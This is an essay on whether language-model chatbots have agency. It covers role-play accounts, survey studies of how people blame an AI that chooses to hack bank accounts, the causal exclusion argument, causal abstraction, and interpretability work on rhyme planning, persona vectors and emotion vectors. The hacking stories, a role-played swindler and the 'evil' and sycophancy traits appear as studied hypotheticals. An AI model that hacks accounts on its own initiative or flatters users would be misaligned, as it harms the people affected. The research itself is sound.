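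A game of make-believe can also teach us about the real world. If someone says that Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot, we can find the town on a map by imagining Italy as a boot. Mallory thinks we treat pocket calculators similarly, as if they understood our questions and answered them. We can trust the answers because the calculator is reliable. A user who reads the apology about Michael Batkin is likewise supposed to imagine that someone has looked for a record and found none. She can still learn from it that the model is unlikely to give her reliable information about Batkin.

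Mallory accepts that some users believe a chatbot is a person. He argues that most do not, because otherwise we would have to accept that a huge number of people are deluded. But a user might think, without delusion or pretence, that a chatbot has a lot of information and tends to share it when asked. If Dennett is right about beliefs and desires, the user might even be correct to say that it knows things.

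Mallory's account also leaves open what causes the replies. ELIZA produced all of DOCTOR's lines, and those lines determined what the secretary was supposed to imagine. Mallory himself separates whether a network's internal states represent anything from whether its output has meaning, so a literally meaningless apology could still have come from something like a preference.

*What are large language models doing?* (Frankish 2024) treats the model as the one playing the game, rather than the user, as in Mallory's account. Frankish adopts Dennett's intentional stance and concludes that chatbots have many beliefs but only one basic desire, which is to play what he calls the chat game. The aim of the game is to give replies that would be cooperative by the standards of human conversation. He therefore holds that chatbots never assert, advise or apologise, and that "I apologize" is only a move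 in the game.

Frankish attributes more desires to people than to chatbots because what people say is connected with many other things they do. This difference was clear in 2024, but it is less clear for coding agents, whose words are connected with the files they edit and the programs they run.

### A role that is never dropped

Murray Shanahan also thinks of chatbots as performers. In the role-play account he published with Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds in 2023, a chatbot plays a character, and we can say what the character knows or wants without saying that the network literally does. The network can maintain several characters at once, as long as they all fit the conversation so far, instead of settling on one at the start. Researchers can test this with the game of Twenty Questions.

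This differs from Mallory's account in the case of a coding agent that works overnight while nobody reads its messages. On Mallory's account, there seems to be no game of make-believe, because nobody is there to imagine anything. But on Shanahan's account, the model is still playing a helpful programmer, and the commands it writes still run. Shanahan and his co-authors emphasise that role play can have real consequences. If a chatbot playing a swindler tricks someone into sending money, the victim still loses the money.

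We normally understand role play by contrast with what the player does the rest of the time. Actors go home after the play, and Keeling and Street's Roberta can stop playing the queen. A chat model can switch to another character, but it may never stop performing and speak for itself. Shanahan and his co-authors accept this and do not think a more authentic voice is hidden behind the characters.

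Never dropping a role does not by itself make it real. A spy who lives under a false identity until she dies is still pretending. But she has other beliefs and aims, which explain why she keeps up the act and would lead her to behave differently if her employers called her home. If the network has no such aims, calling the Assistant a role means only that the same network would have produced a different character in response to different text, not that the Assistant's desires are pretended.

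A defender of the role-play account could appeal to Congdon's point about prompts that turn a model into a villain, since a person's character is much harder to change. This is a good reason not to assume that a chatbot will want the same things tomorrow, but it doesn't show that the chatbot's desires are only part of an act, because a real desire can be short-lived. To show that, we would need evidence that something else in the network directs the act, or that the apparent desires don't guide what the chatbot does.

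### How people decide what counts as an agent

If people confer agency, psychologists can study how they do it. Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people an animation of simple geometric shapes, and the viewers described a story of pursuit, conflict, fear and escape. The shapes had no goals, so the experiment is a good reason not to infer that something is an agent just because people naturally describe it as one. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, think fluent text affects us much as clouds do when we see faces in them. They add that grammar may strengthen the effect, because a sentence that begins "ChatGPT says" already presents ChatGPT as a speaker.

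Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, ran five studies of how people judge causes and blame when an AI is involved. The participants were English speakers in the UK and the US, 50 in the first study and around 160 in each of the others. Each read a short story in which someone lost money after bank accounts were hacked. They rated each party from 0 to 100 on how much it caused the loss, how much it was to blame and how well it could have foreseen the outcome. They also rated how likely the loss would have been without that party's contribution.

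In the first study, a user asked an AI to make money, and the AI chose to do it by hacking accounts. On average, participants rated the AI 80 for causing the loss and the user 42. When they explained their ratings, 26% of the explanations mentioned intention or foresight, 20% autonomy, and 18% norm-breaking.

The second study varied how much the AI decided for itself, and the third swapped the human and the AI. The average ratings were as follows.

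| What happened in the story | Human as cause | AI as cause | Blame for human | Blame for AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human told AI to hack accounts | 82 | 62 | 87 | 47 |
| Human asked for money, AI chose to hack | 51 | 80 | 50 | 74 |
| AI chose both the goal and the hack | 48 | 78 | 49 | 73 |
| AI told human to hack accounts | 84 | 56 | 87 | 57 |
| AI asked for money, human chose to hack | 93 | 27 | 94 | 26 |

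Participants apparently cared a lot about who chose the hack, but not about who chose the goal. In the third story, the AI hacked the accounts because it wanted more influence over society, but its ratings were no higher than in the second. They also judged humans more harshly than AIs for the same act, giving a blame rating of 47 to an AI that hacked accounts on a human's orders and 87 to a human who did so on an AI's orders.

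This partly supports Hart. Following orders excused the AI, somewhat as being forced by a bully excused Smith, but it did not excuse the human. The ratings of causes also seem to reflect more than beliefs about what made a difference. When the human gave the order, participants thought the loss would have been about as unlikely without the human as without the AI, but they still rated the human much higher as a cause. So when people say that someone caused a harm, they may partly be holding that person responsible. Geach's objection still applies, because the finding is about when people use the words, and people can use a word to blame someone without blame being part of its meaning.

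In the fourth study, Carro and Lagnado added a developer who had either skipped safety tests or ignored what they revealed. Participants rated the developer as a major cause in both versions. They rated the user lower than in the second study, and the AI about the same. This is mildly reassuring for Timaite and Castelle, since people did not excuse the developer just because the AI had made the decision. But the stories made the developer's negligence obvious, and a company accused of agency washing presumably would not do that. Carro and Lagnado also cite a 2024 study by Joo, in which people who saw more of a mind in an AI blamed it more and held the human less accountable.

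The fifth study divided the AI into two parts. A language model interpreted the user's request and worked out the steps, and an "agentic tool" carried them out. When the user had ordered the hack, this hardly affected the ratings. When the user had only asked for money, the average ratings of each party as a cause were:

| Party | AI described as one system | AI described as two parts |
|---|---|---|
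| Human | 51 | 25 |
| AI as a whole | 80 | |
| Language model | | 69 |
| Agentic tool | | 78 |

Carro and Lagnado report that the AI's rating fell from 80 to 69, but the lower figure is for the language model alone. The tool scored nearly as high as the undivided AI had. The human's rating fell by half, although the human had done exactly the same thing in both cases. Participants rated each party separately, so they could have rated an additional party without lowering anyone else's rating. They also rated the tool above the language model, although the language model had done the planning. If agency involves working out what different actions would lead to, the language model was the better candidate for the agent, and causal ratings are not a reliable guide to which party people think has agency or which party actually has it.

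These comparisons use ratings for the undivided AI from the second study, whose participants were on average about eight years younger than those in the fifth. Differences between the two groups might explain some of the 26-point drop, though probably not all of it. All five studies used the same kind of crime, and earlier research suggests that the setting matters. Carro and Lagnado cite studies in which people blamed self-driving cars more than the humans involved, blamed a robot less than a person for the same decision in farming, and treated humans and AI about equally in healthcare.

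Such studies can show which features of a story lead people to call something a cause or to blame it. They cannot show whether language models make decisions, because no model took part and the stories stated what the AI had decided. Even if agency is a social licence, a questionnaire can reveal only part of it, since Anicker and colleagues think that people acquire and monitor the licence in social practices. The fifth study shows that people's judgments of agency depend on how we describe a system, but not that agency itself does. A different description of the wiring might also change people's minds about what caused a fire, but it would not change how the fire had started.

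## Whether something derivative can also be a cause

Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to get into her neighbour's email account, and it refuses. We might say that it refused because it judged the request harmful. An engineer could answer that the network's calculations are enough to produce every word, so even if the chatbot has judgments and preferences, they have no effect on what it says.

Jaegwon Kim gave the best-known version of this argument, which philosophers call the exclusion argument. His subject was the human mind. If events in the brain are enough to make an arm go up, he thought, there is no work left for a distinct mental state to do. For the chatbot, the argument goes like this:

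1. The weights, the input and the sampling together fix the reply.
2. The judgment that the request is harmful depends entirely on what happens in the network, but it is not identical with any of it.
3. Nothing has two sufficient causes, except by coincidence, as when two snipers happen to shoot the same person at the same moment.
4. So the judgment does not cause the reply.

The disappearing agent argument had a premise much like the third, and Himmelreich treats the two arguments as versions of one problem.

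### Testing the premises

The first premise is true if we also fix how the hardware rounds numbers. But the cause that competes with the judgment is the pattern of activations that realises it (the pattern whose presence amounts to the model's making that judgment), not the weights and the input. The weights and the input produce the reply through the activations, so if one sufficient cause ruled out all others, they would rule out the activations too. As Weslake (2024) points out in *Exclusion Excluded*, the third premise therefore needs an exception for causes in the same chain.

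The argument also seems to apply to the activations themselves. Activations are numbers, which a chip stores as electrical charges. The same network can run on different chips, so the activations are no more identical with particular charges than the judgment is with particular activations. If the argument works, the charges exclude the activations as causes, and the engineer's multiplications cause nothing either. Weslake thinks the same problem arises for every science above the most basic one, although Kim disagreed. Someone could accept that only fundamental physics describes causes, but that would be no reason to deny that agency in particular is a cause.

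One way to reject the second premise is to say that the judgment is a pattern of activations, so there is only one cause. But the model may judge both a request about email and a request about poison harmful, and the two requests produce different patterns, so the judgment can't be identical with either exact pattern. We could still say that each individual act of judging is a particular pattern. That leaves open whether the pattern led to a refusal because it was a judgment of harm or because it consisted of exactly those numbers.

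The premise would also be false if the judgment could vary while everything in the network stayed the same. But the judgment would then be less likely to be a cause than if it depended on the network. As Weslake argues about dualism, if the physical causes are complete, changing something that does not depend on them would have no further effects.

Kim called the third premise "virtually an analytic truth with not much content". It is plausible for the snipers, who act independently, but a judgment is not independent of the pattern that realises it. Karen Bennett has argued that causes on different levels can both produce an effect without coincidence. Kim also held that a higher-level state inherits whatever causal power it has from its realiser. His opponents can accept this, because a state that inherits causal power still has it.

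Kim said that his argument rested on an ordinary, intuitive understanding of causation. Blanchard, Murray and Lombrozo tested this in *Experiments on causal exclusion* (2022). In one story, lizards on a fictional planet get damaged arteries from eating plants called yorgis. In one version, yorgis can consist of either of two kinds of molecule, one heavy and one sharp, which do the damage in different ways. Across three experiments, people were willing to count both the higher-level property and its realisers as causes, and saw no problem with an effect regularly having both. Blanchard and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary people could be wrong about causation, but Kim can't rely on ordinary people agreeing with him.

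### Woodward's test

According to James Woodward's interventionism, one thing causes another if some intervention on the first would change the second, with other relevant factors held fixed. The judgment seems to meet this condition. If researchers removed it and the chatbot then answered the question about the email account, the judgment would be a cause of the refusal.

Michael Baumgartner objected that nobody can carry out this test properly. Removing the judgment requires changing the activations, which also affect the reply, so the experiment seems to change two possible causes at once.

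Weslake answers that we need to hold fixed only factors that could vary independently of the one we are testing. People normally test causes this way. To find out whether warming a room melts chocolate, we don't hold the average motion of the air molecules fixed, because that would also fix the temperature. In Weslake's formal version, two variables can appear in the same causal model only if they can be set to every combination of their values. The judgment and the full pattern that realises it fail this condition, so we test each in a model that leaves out the other. I see no good reason to apply a stricter test to judgments than to temperatures.

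Weslake also describes a case that interventionism handles badly. When a pocket calculator adds 7 and 5, the meaning of its internal states depends on both their physical character and how people interpret them. If we keep the interpretation fixed, we can change the meaning only by changing the physical states, which changes the display. Meaning therefore passes Woodward's test. But if we keep the physical states fixed and change the interpretation, the meaning changes and the display stays the same. Weslake agrees with Michael Rescorla that what the states mean does not cause what the calculator displays.

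Requiring a cause to make a difference even when the physical states stay fixed would rule out air as a cause of a match's lighting, since the match still lights if we keep the oxygen and remove the other gases. Weslake concludes that interventionists need to explain the difference between the two cases. Until they do, an experiment on activations cannot by itself show that a chatbot's judgment is a cause if part of what makes it a judgment is how people interpret it.

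### Causes that fit their effects

Stephen Yablo imagined a pigeon that has learned to peck at red things and pecks at a crimson triangle. The crimson color was enough to make it peck, but it would have pecked at a scarlet triangle too, so it seems better to say that it pecked because the triangle was red. Yablo's principle of proportionality is that a cause should be specific enough to account for its effect and no more specific.

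List's condition for a difference-making cause, which he had worked out earlier with Peter Menzies, captures the same idea. Allowing for sampling, the judgment meets it if, in situations much like the actual one, the chatbot would very probably refuse with the judgment and very probably wouldn't without it. Here are some invented figures for the email request:

| What happens in the network | Does the model judge the request harmful? | Chance of refusal |
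|---|---|---|
| The actual pattern of activations occurs | Yes | 0.97 |
| A slightly different pattern occurs | Yes | 0.97 |
| A researcher removes the judgment and changes as little else as possible | No | 0.04 |

Many patterns realise the judgment, and all the nearby ones lead to refusal. If the actual pattern had not occurred, a nearby one probably would have, and the chatbot would still have refused. So the exact pattern makes no difference to whether it refuses, but the judgment does.

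List and Menzies call a causal relation like this one realisation-insensitive, because it still holds when the higher-level state is realised slightly differently. They then use Kim's principle against him. If the judgment is a cause, and causes at different levels exclude each other, then the exact pattern in the engineer's explanation is not a cause.

Whether this reasoning applies to a real chatbot depends on its network. Suppose one pattern led to a refusal, while another that also realised the judgment led to a full answer with a warning. The judgment would then no longer explain the refusal, and we would have to mention the pattern.

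### Objections to proportionality

The pattern probably causes something. If a researcher copied that exact pattern into a run where the user asks for a recipe, the chatbot might well refuse to give it. The exact pattern seems to make no difference in the table only because we compared it with neighbouring patterns. If we compare it with the pattern that a recipe request normally produces, it makes a difference too. For List and Menzies, which situations are close enough to count depends on context, so the same pattern can be a cause in one conversation and not in another.

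It also matters which effect we are explaining. The judgment may explain why the chatbot refused, but perhaps only the exact pattern explains why it wrote "I can't help with that" instead of "I'm sorry, but no".

Taken strictly, proportionality also favours strange causes. A chatbot may refuse when it judges a request harmful, and also when it doesn't recognise a name. The state of either judging a request harmful or failing to recognise a name would then fit its refusals better than the judgment alone does, but nobody would give that either-or state as the reason it refused to help with the email account. List and Menzies can reply that only situations similar to the actual one count, and that in those the chatbot recognised everything it needed to. That reply is reasonable, but it again depends on our choice of situations.

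Another objection comes from a footnote by Blanchard and colleagues. For the judgment to lead to refusal however it is realised, every realiser's background conditions must be in place, whereas one pattern needs only its own conditions to lead to refusal. If we want causal claims that require as little as possible of the background, we should prefer the claim about the pattern.

Proportionality is probably better as a guide to which cause we should mention than as a test of whether something is a cause. Such a guide is enough to answer the exclusion argument, as long as we reject Kim's third premise instead of using it to argue that the activations aren't causes.

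### Program explanation

Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit proposed a compromise. They distinguished an efficacious state, which produces the effect, from a programming state, which ensures that some efficacious state or other will be present to produce it. For example, a shop's policy of opening at nine ensures that somebody unlocks the door, but on Tuesday Maria's hand turns the key. The policy explains why the door would have opened even if Maria had been ill, which a description of her hand turning the key leaves out.

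In the same way, the judgment would program for the refusal, and the activations would produce it. This is modest enough for most engineers to accept. Himmelreich takes Jackson and Pettit to be describing two kinds of cause, but one could also say that programming is only a way of explaining and that the activations do all the causing. For predicting or changing what a chatbot does, it matters little which of these we say, because the same facts about what would happen are true on both. (Fred Dretske's distinction between triggering and structuring causes is similar. A prompt triggers a refusal, while training helped to structure the network so that such prompts have this result.)

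### From states to agents

Himmelreich applies these replies to agents. On the simplest one, causes at different levels don't compete, so a person and her intention can both cause the cup to be in her hand. He also sketches a more ambitious account that uses List and Menzies's conditions. He takes an agent at a particular time to be a bundle of properties, partly made up of mental states. Suppose a woman would have reached for the cup even if her intention had been slightly different. Then the woman made the difference, rather than that particular intention.

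Himmelreich acknowledges a problem with this account. List and Menzies wanted to show that mental states cause what people do, but here the agent excludes mental states as causes. Himmelreich answers that each level has its own effects. The agent causes the result of the action, while the intention causes something like the bodily movement that realises this result. This is consistent, but people who say that she has the cup because she wanted coffee usually mean that wanting coffee helped cause her to have the cup.

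The account also doesn't fit every action. In the invented figures, the chance that the Assistant refuses the email request without the judgment of harm is only 0.04. The Assistant is still present in that case and usually helps, so the judgment is a better candidate for the cause of the refusal than the Assistant's presence. Its presence might be the better explanation if the Assistant would have refused on some other ground, such as privacy.

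### Causal abstraction

The claim that the judgment causes the refusal is part of a simple model of the chatbot, in which it refuses requests it judges harmful and answers the rest. Causal abstraction is a formal test of whether such a model is true of a network.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) explains it with a puzzle that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. The player sees two pairs of objects and has to say whether the pairs are alike, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or in neither. A natural hypothesis is that the player works out whether the first pair matches, then whether the second does, and then compares the results.

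To test this on a network, a researcher runs it on two different inputs and copies part of its internal state from one run into the other. This is an interchange intervention. Here is an example:

| Run | First pair | Second pair | Are the pairs alike? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Two diamonds (match) | A smile and a frown (differ) | No |
| B | A star and a circle (differ) | Two smiles (match) | No |
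| A, with the result for the second pair copied from B | Match | Match | Yes, if the hypothesis is right |

The correct answer in both original runs is "no", so if the network outputs "yes" after the swap, the researcher can't merely have copied the answer from B. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) defines *interchange intervention accuracy* as the proportion of such swaps in which the network's output matches the simple model's prediction.

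In the general definition, L is the network, H is the simple model, τ translates states of L into states of H, and ω translates interventions on L into interventions on H. The two fit exactly if, for every intervention i that the translation covers,

τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

This means we get the same result whether we intervene on the network and translate the outcome, or translate the intervention and run the simple model. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) adds that such agreement does not show where in the network each of the simple model's variables is. For that, we need an alignment, which assigns each variable its own separate part of the network.

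In a small network that Geiger and colleagues describe, two units are both zero if the objects in the second pair match, and one of them is positive if they differ. In trained networks, variables rarely correspond to particular neurons this neatly. Geiger and others found in an earlier study that no groups of neurons corresponded to the variables in a network that had learned the puzzle. They did find the variables after rotating the space of activations, which means describing it by directions that each mix many neurons.

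We could test the chatbot's judgment by swapping it between the email request and a harmless question in French. If the simple model is right, the chatbot should refuse the harmless question and help with the break-in. The refusal should be in French, since otherwise we may have copied the whole reply and not just the judgment.

We also need a reason to call the swapped state a judgment. Geiger and colleagues say a state represents something only if it carries information about that thing, the system uses the information, and the state can be wrong about it. Suppose a user asks how to kill a frozen program and the chatbot refuses. If the state that normally responds to harmful requests is active, and suppressing it makes the chatbot answer, we can reasonably say that the chatbot misjudged the request. If the state only registered the word "kill", it would be correct, because the request contains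 that word.

### When every network passes

The test has a serious loophole. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder et al., 2025) proves, under five assumptions, that if any translation is allowed, every algorithm for a task is an abstraction of every network that performs it. The possible inputs must be countable, as texts are. Each layer must preserve all the information about the input and be able to lead to any of the outputs. The network must have enough room to fit the algorithm's steps in the right order, and it must perform the task correctly.

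The proof works because each layer's activations identify the input. A complicated enough translation can use them to compute the values the algorithm's variables should have, and then select activations that lead to the answer the algorithm predicts. In effect, the translation runs the algorithm, but the algorithm is attributed to the network.

Sutter and colleagues showed that this can happen in practice. They gave language models unfinished sentences, such as one in which Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to somebody, where the next word should be "Juana". The algorithm had one internal variable, for the order in which the names appeared. With a flexible translation, it perfectly matched models with random weights, which had learned nothing. One model, with 410 million weights, began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but with the most flexible translation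 the algorithm matched it almost perfectly from the start.

A researcher with a flexible enough translation might "find" a judgment of harm in a network never trained on text. Attributing goals has the same problem, because if any goal counts, everything is pursuing one.

A common remedy is to allow only linear translations, such as rotations. In the mango experiment, these came close to a perfect score only once the model was fully trained, as we would hope. But Sutter and colleagues admit they cannot justify the restriction, and networks need not store everything linearly. Geiger and colleagues mention small networks that store sequences in a non-linear way, but knew of no such case in a pretrained language model. They also consider requiring translations to be natural, or an independent account of what internal states represent. It is less clear how a researcher would apply either requirement.

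Another remedy is to test the translation on new cases. When Sutter and colleagues tested theirs on names that were not in its training data, it did badly. Geiger and colleagues accept even a contrived translation as showing that a network implements an algorithm, because we can use it to control the network. But they think it explains little unless it also helps to predict what the network will do with unfamiliar inputs.

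The most important restriction for claims about agency seems to be that a translation must work on cases it wasn't fitted to. If we say that a chatbot judges requests harmful, our claim also covers requests that nobody has tried yet. A translation fitted to requests about hacking should therefore work for requests about poison or fraud, preferably in several languages. If it doesn't, we may have found only a state that responds to hacking.

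### What the chatbot would have said

All these replies depend on what a chatbot would have said if something had been different, and sampling makes this ambiguous. Suppose a chatbot had a 60% chance of refusing a request, and it refused. With slightly different wording, the chance would have been 70%. These probabilities alone don't determine whether it would have refused the reworded request on that occasion.

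Beckers (2026) says in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* that there is a 70% chance that it would. To find out what a model might have said, we can run it on the other prompt as many times as we like, and what it actually said adds no further information.

Two other research teams use a method that carries information about the random draw over from the actual run to the imagined one. It rules out any alternative whose probability is multiplied by a smaller factor than that of the actual outcome. The chance of refusal is multiplied by 0.7/0.6, or about 1.17, and the chance of an answer by 0.3/0.4, or 0.75. The method therefore rules out an answer, and the chatbot would certainly have refused again. Beckers regards this as a deliberate bias towards outcomes close to the actual one, which is useful for some purposes, such as comparing models with fewer samples. It is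 a hindrance if we are looking for small changes to a prompt that would have led to a very different reply.

We could instead describe the software exactly as it runs, including the program that generates the random numbers. But if this program takes its seed from the clock, what the chatbot would have said may depend on when we imagine asking. Beckers prefers to treat sampling as truly random, as its designers intend us to, and proves that running the model on the other prompt is then the right method.

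This works well for general claims. Removing the judgment lowers the chance of refusal from 0.97 to 0.04, so the judgment makes refusals much more likely. (Beckers considers only changes to the prompt, but it is natural to treat changes to activations the same way.) For a single run with a recorded seed, though, we can also recover the random number the software used. Suppose, to simplify, that the software refuses whenever this number is below the chance of refusal, and that the number was 0.02. The chatbot would then have refused with or without the judgment. So a state can cause refusals in general without having made the difference to a particular refusal.

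### Which derivative things can be causes

Agency could be derivative by consisting in simpler facts or by depending on an observer. The exclusion argument applies to the first kind, but it fails. A judgment that consists in activations can be a cause of a reply because the reply would have been different without it, just as a traffic jam can delay an ambulance that would otherwise have arrived sooner. This doesn't show that any chatbot has such judgments, but it means researchers can look for them without first finding something in the network beyond its calculations.

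If agency depends on an observer, it is much harder to see how it could help select the words. If observers changed their minds about whether the chatbot is an agent but every activation stayed the same, the reply would stay the same too, as the calculator's display would. The activations that observers have in mind may still be causes, but the observers' opinion adds nothing to their effect.

Things that depend on observers can have effects. People treat banknotes as money, so a baker who recognises one will hand over a loaf of bread for it. Nobody plays the baker's role between a prompt and the next token, so a chatbot's status as an agent can affect its words only if somebody's belief in that status has entered the training data or the text of the conversation.

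## What has been found inside models when they select words

Researchers looking for a judgment or a plan inside a network might use a probe to find that a state is present, or steering to find that it controls the output. Showing that the state works as a goal is much harder. They would have to show that the model chooses different words in different circumstances to bring about the same result.

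*They Infer What You Meant* (2026) studies messages whose senders want something they don't literally say. Probes could read the sender's intent from the activations of models that did not act on it by default. Steering could make them act on it, so the models had the information but were not using it. Such a finding gives little support to any of the three claims about agency, because even someone who thinks that agency is only an attribution can accept that a network stores information it doesn't use.

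### Writing towards a rhyme

The best-known evidence of a plan comes from rhyming couplets. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model added "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". It could have produced the same line either by writing about hunger and looking for a rhyme only at the last word, or by choosing "rabbit" first and writing a line that led there.

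The researchers therefore examined the activations at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit" instead. The words before the rhyme also changed to suit the new ending, from "like a starving" to "a powerful". The researchers could also insert a word that neither rhymed nor fitted the context, such as "green", and the model would write it instead of a rhyme.

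In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) count a model as planning only if an early state causes a later word (forward planning) and also causes the words that lead up to it (backward planning). When a model writes "The capital of Texas is Austin", a state for "Austin" may be active as soon as the model processes "Texas", and removing that state may stop it from writing "Austin". But the model would have written "is" whatever the capital was, so it did not plan backward from "Austin".

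The carrot couplet meets both conditions and supports the claim that a plan can be a derived cause. Someone who explains that the model wrote "starving" because it was planning to end the line with "rabbit" is describing a state that existed before "starving" and affected it, not just making sense of the line afterwards. However, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) point out in *What's the Plan?* that the evidence consists of a few persuasive examples from one closed model, which outsiders cannot check.

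### Whether other models plan

In August 2025, Nainani, Watts and colleagues, in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, gave the carrot line to Gemma 2 2B, an open model with about two billion weights. The model completed the rhyme with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." The researchers looked for features that pointed to a later word and that, when suppressed, removed that word and changed the words before it. They found none. The features for "habit" affected the output only just before the model wrote that word. Some of the other features involved responded to sounds such as "et", and others to words of compulsion such as "must". Gemma seems to have improvised the rhyme rather than planned it.

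The same model did plan in some programming tasks. In one, it had to sort a list of pairs by the second item in each pair. After naming the list, it wrote a comma, which allows an instruction about how to sort to follow. A feature for "1", the number that picks out the second item, was already active. When the researchers suppressed this feature, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the program failed its test.

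Nainani and colleagues examined 60 tasks that the model could solve. They found planning in 13 and improvisation in 11, and could not classify the rest. The base model, which had not been instruction-tuned, solved all the improvisation tasks but only 7 of the 13 planning tasks. In one of its failures, it was planning toward two tokens at once, a "2" that belonged in the correct formula and a minus sign that did not. When the researchers suppressed the minus sign, the base model produced the correct formula. This suggests that instruction tuning helps a model choose between plans that pre-training had already made possible.

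Maar and colleagues used a simpler method on 23 open models with between 1 and 32 billion weights. They sorted first lines by rhyme, for example lines ending in "-ing" and lines ending in "-ight". For each rhyme they averaged the activations at the end of 85 lines. If a(ing) and a(ight) are these averages, the change that steers a model from one rhyme to the other is

v = 1.5 × [a(ight) − a(ing)]

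The researchers added the steering vector v at a single token, then let the model continue as usual. After a line ending in "a bird's wing", Gemma 2 9B normally wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". With steering, it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". The two lines first differ right after "above", several words before the rhyme.

To test for backward planning, Maar and colleagues deleted the first line of each couplet and the last word of the second, then had the model complete what remained. For example, "Soaring above bathed in a golden" suggests "light" even to someone who never saw the first line. All the models recovered the original rhyme more often than chance. They recovered the new rhyme from steered lines about as often as they recovered the original rhyme from unsteered ones. Maar and colleagues conclude that planning is universal in models with at least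 a billion weights.

Hanna and Ameisen got less encouraging results from Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights. At the end of the first line, they turned down the features for the original rhyme and turned up those for another. The largest model switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which is respectable given that it normally rhymes only about 60% of the time. The steering also changed the middle of the next line, but the steered model was just as likely to produce the new rhyme after the words it had written without steering.

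This looks like forward planning with little backward planning. The results may differ from Maar and colleagues' partly because the two tests define success differently. A line whose wording only slightly favoured its rhyme could beat chance in Maar and colleagues' test and still make no visible difference in Hanna and Ameisen's. The scene could also explain some of this preference, because a first line that ends in "night" makes "light" a likely word whether or not the model is planning to rhyme.

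Hanna and Ameisen found better evidence of planning in an easier task. To complete "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to write "an" if the next word will be "accountant". The largest model usually did this, while the two smallest always wrote "a". Features for "accountant" were active before the article, and switching them off made "an" less likely. Some of the smaller models could calculate that one dog was left but did not choose the verb to match, and wrote "there are 1 dog".

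Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tested where in the text the information about the rhyme affects what the model writes. They studied three families of open models, the largest with 70 billion weights. In the largest model of each family, a probe at the line break could predict the coming rhyme well. They then replaced the activations at either the last word of the first line or the line break with those from a run in which the first line ended with a different rhyme. The table shows how often the second line took on the other rhyme when they replaced the activations in every layer at each position.

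| Model | Replaced at the last word | Replaced at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

In Qwen and Llama, the information was present at the line break but had almost no effect there, and the models continued to rely on the last word of the first line. Gemma moved the information to the line break about halfway through its layers and then relied on it there. Five attention heads, the parts of a network that copy information from one token to another, moved most of it. Each figure in the table comes from only five pairs of prompts, but the gap between Gemma and the other models is far too large to be explained by the small sample.

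A model that improvised its rhymes would still have to look back at the last word to find one, so changing that word's activations would change the rhyme even without a plan. This matters for Maar and colleagues' claim that planning is universal, because steering at the last word worked in all their models, but steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. For the other models, the case for planning depends on the changes in the middle of the line, where Hanna and Ameisen found little sign of planning in Qwen.

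Some models plan a few words ahead, at least sometimes, and others produce similar text without planning. We cannot tell which from the text alone. Planning increased with size in Hanna and Ameisen's tests, so weak planning in fairly small models is poor evidence about the best current ones. But size isn't the only factor, since Ma and Rui found no working plan at the line break in a Llama model more than twice as large as Gemma.

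### Character traits

A planned rhyme concerns a single word, but people who describe a chatbot as an agent usually mean something broader, such as that it wants to please them. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes activation patterns that correspond to traits such as evil, sycophancy (insincere flattery) and a tendency to make things up.

The method starts from a trait's name and description. A program writes prompts that bring the trait out and others that suppress it, and the persona vector is the difference between the activations in the two kinds of response. The researchers tested this on Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Adding the sycophancy vector made a model flatter the user, and adding the evil vector made it talk about unethical acts. How strongly a vector was active before a response began also helped predict how much of the trait the response would show.

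Persona vectors therefore control output across many different questions, but it is less clear that they are motives. A model that invents facts is presumably not aiming to invent them. Sycophancy is a harder case, because a model might flatter people to please them or might simply have a flattering manner. One way to find out would be to steer a model towards sycophancy and then have it talk to someone who hates compliments. If it stopped complimenting them, it would seem to be aiming at their approval; if it carried on, the vector would be more like a manner of speaking than a goal.

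When the researchers subtracted a trait's vector from a model that had picked up a bad trait in training, the trait faded, but the model also became less capable in general. Adding the vector during training worked better. The training data then pushed the model less towards the trait, and the model kept nearly all its abilities. These results are useful to developers, but they are evidence about how training forms a disposition, not about whether the disposition serves an end.

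### Emotions and stated preferences

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, studied states that look more like motives. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories about characters who felt one of 171 emotions, such as calm or desperation. For each emotion, they averaged the model's activations over that emotion's stories and subtracted the average across all the emotions. They also removed patterns common in emotionally neutral text.

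These emotion vectors respond to more than emotional words. In one test, a user says they took Tylenol, and only the number of milligrams varies. As the dose rises to a dangerous level, the "afraid" vector becomes more active and the "calm" vector less so. The vectors also distinguish the user's emotions from those that suit the reply. Their activity at the token just before the Assistant's turn had a correlation of 0.87 with the emotional content of the coming reply, compared with 0.59 for their activity at the end of the user's message.

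To see whether the vectors affect preferences, Sofroniew and colleagues asked the model to choose between pairs of activities from a list of 64. They turned the choices into Elo scores, which are also used to rank chess players. Being trusted with something important to someone scored 2465, putting data into tables 1374, and helping to defraud elderly people 583. Activities that activated the "blissful" vector more tended to score higher, and the opposite was true of the "hostile" vector.

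The researchers then steered the model at the words that named half of the activities, leaving the other half alone. The "blissful" vector raised the scores of the steered activities by an average of 212 points, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, the chance of choosing an option that is d points ahead of its rival is

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

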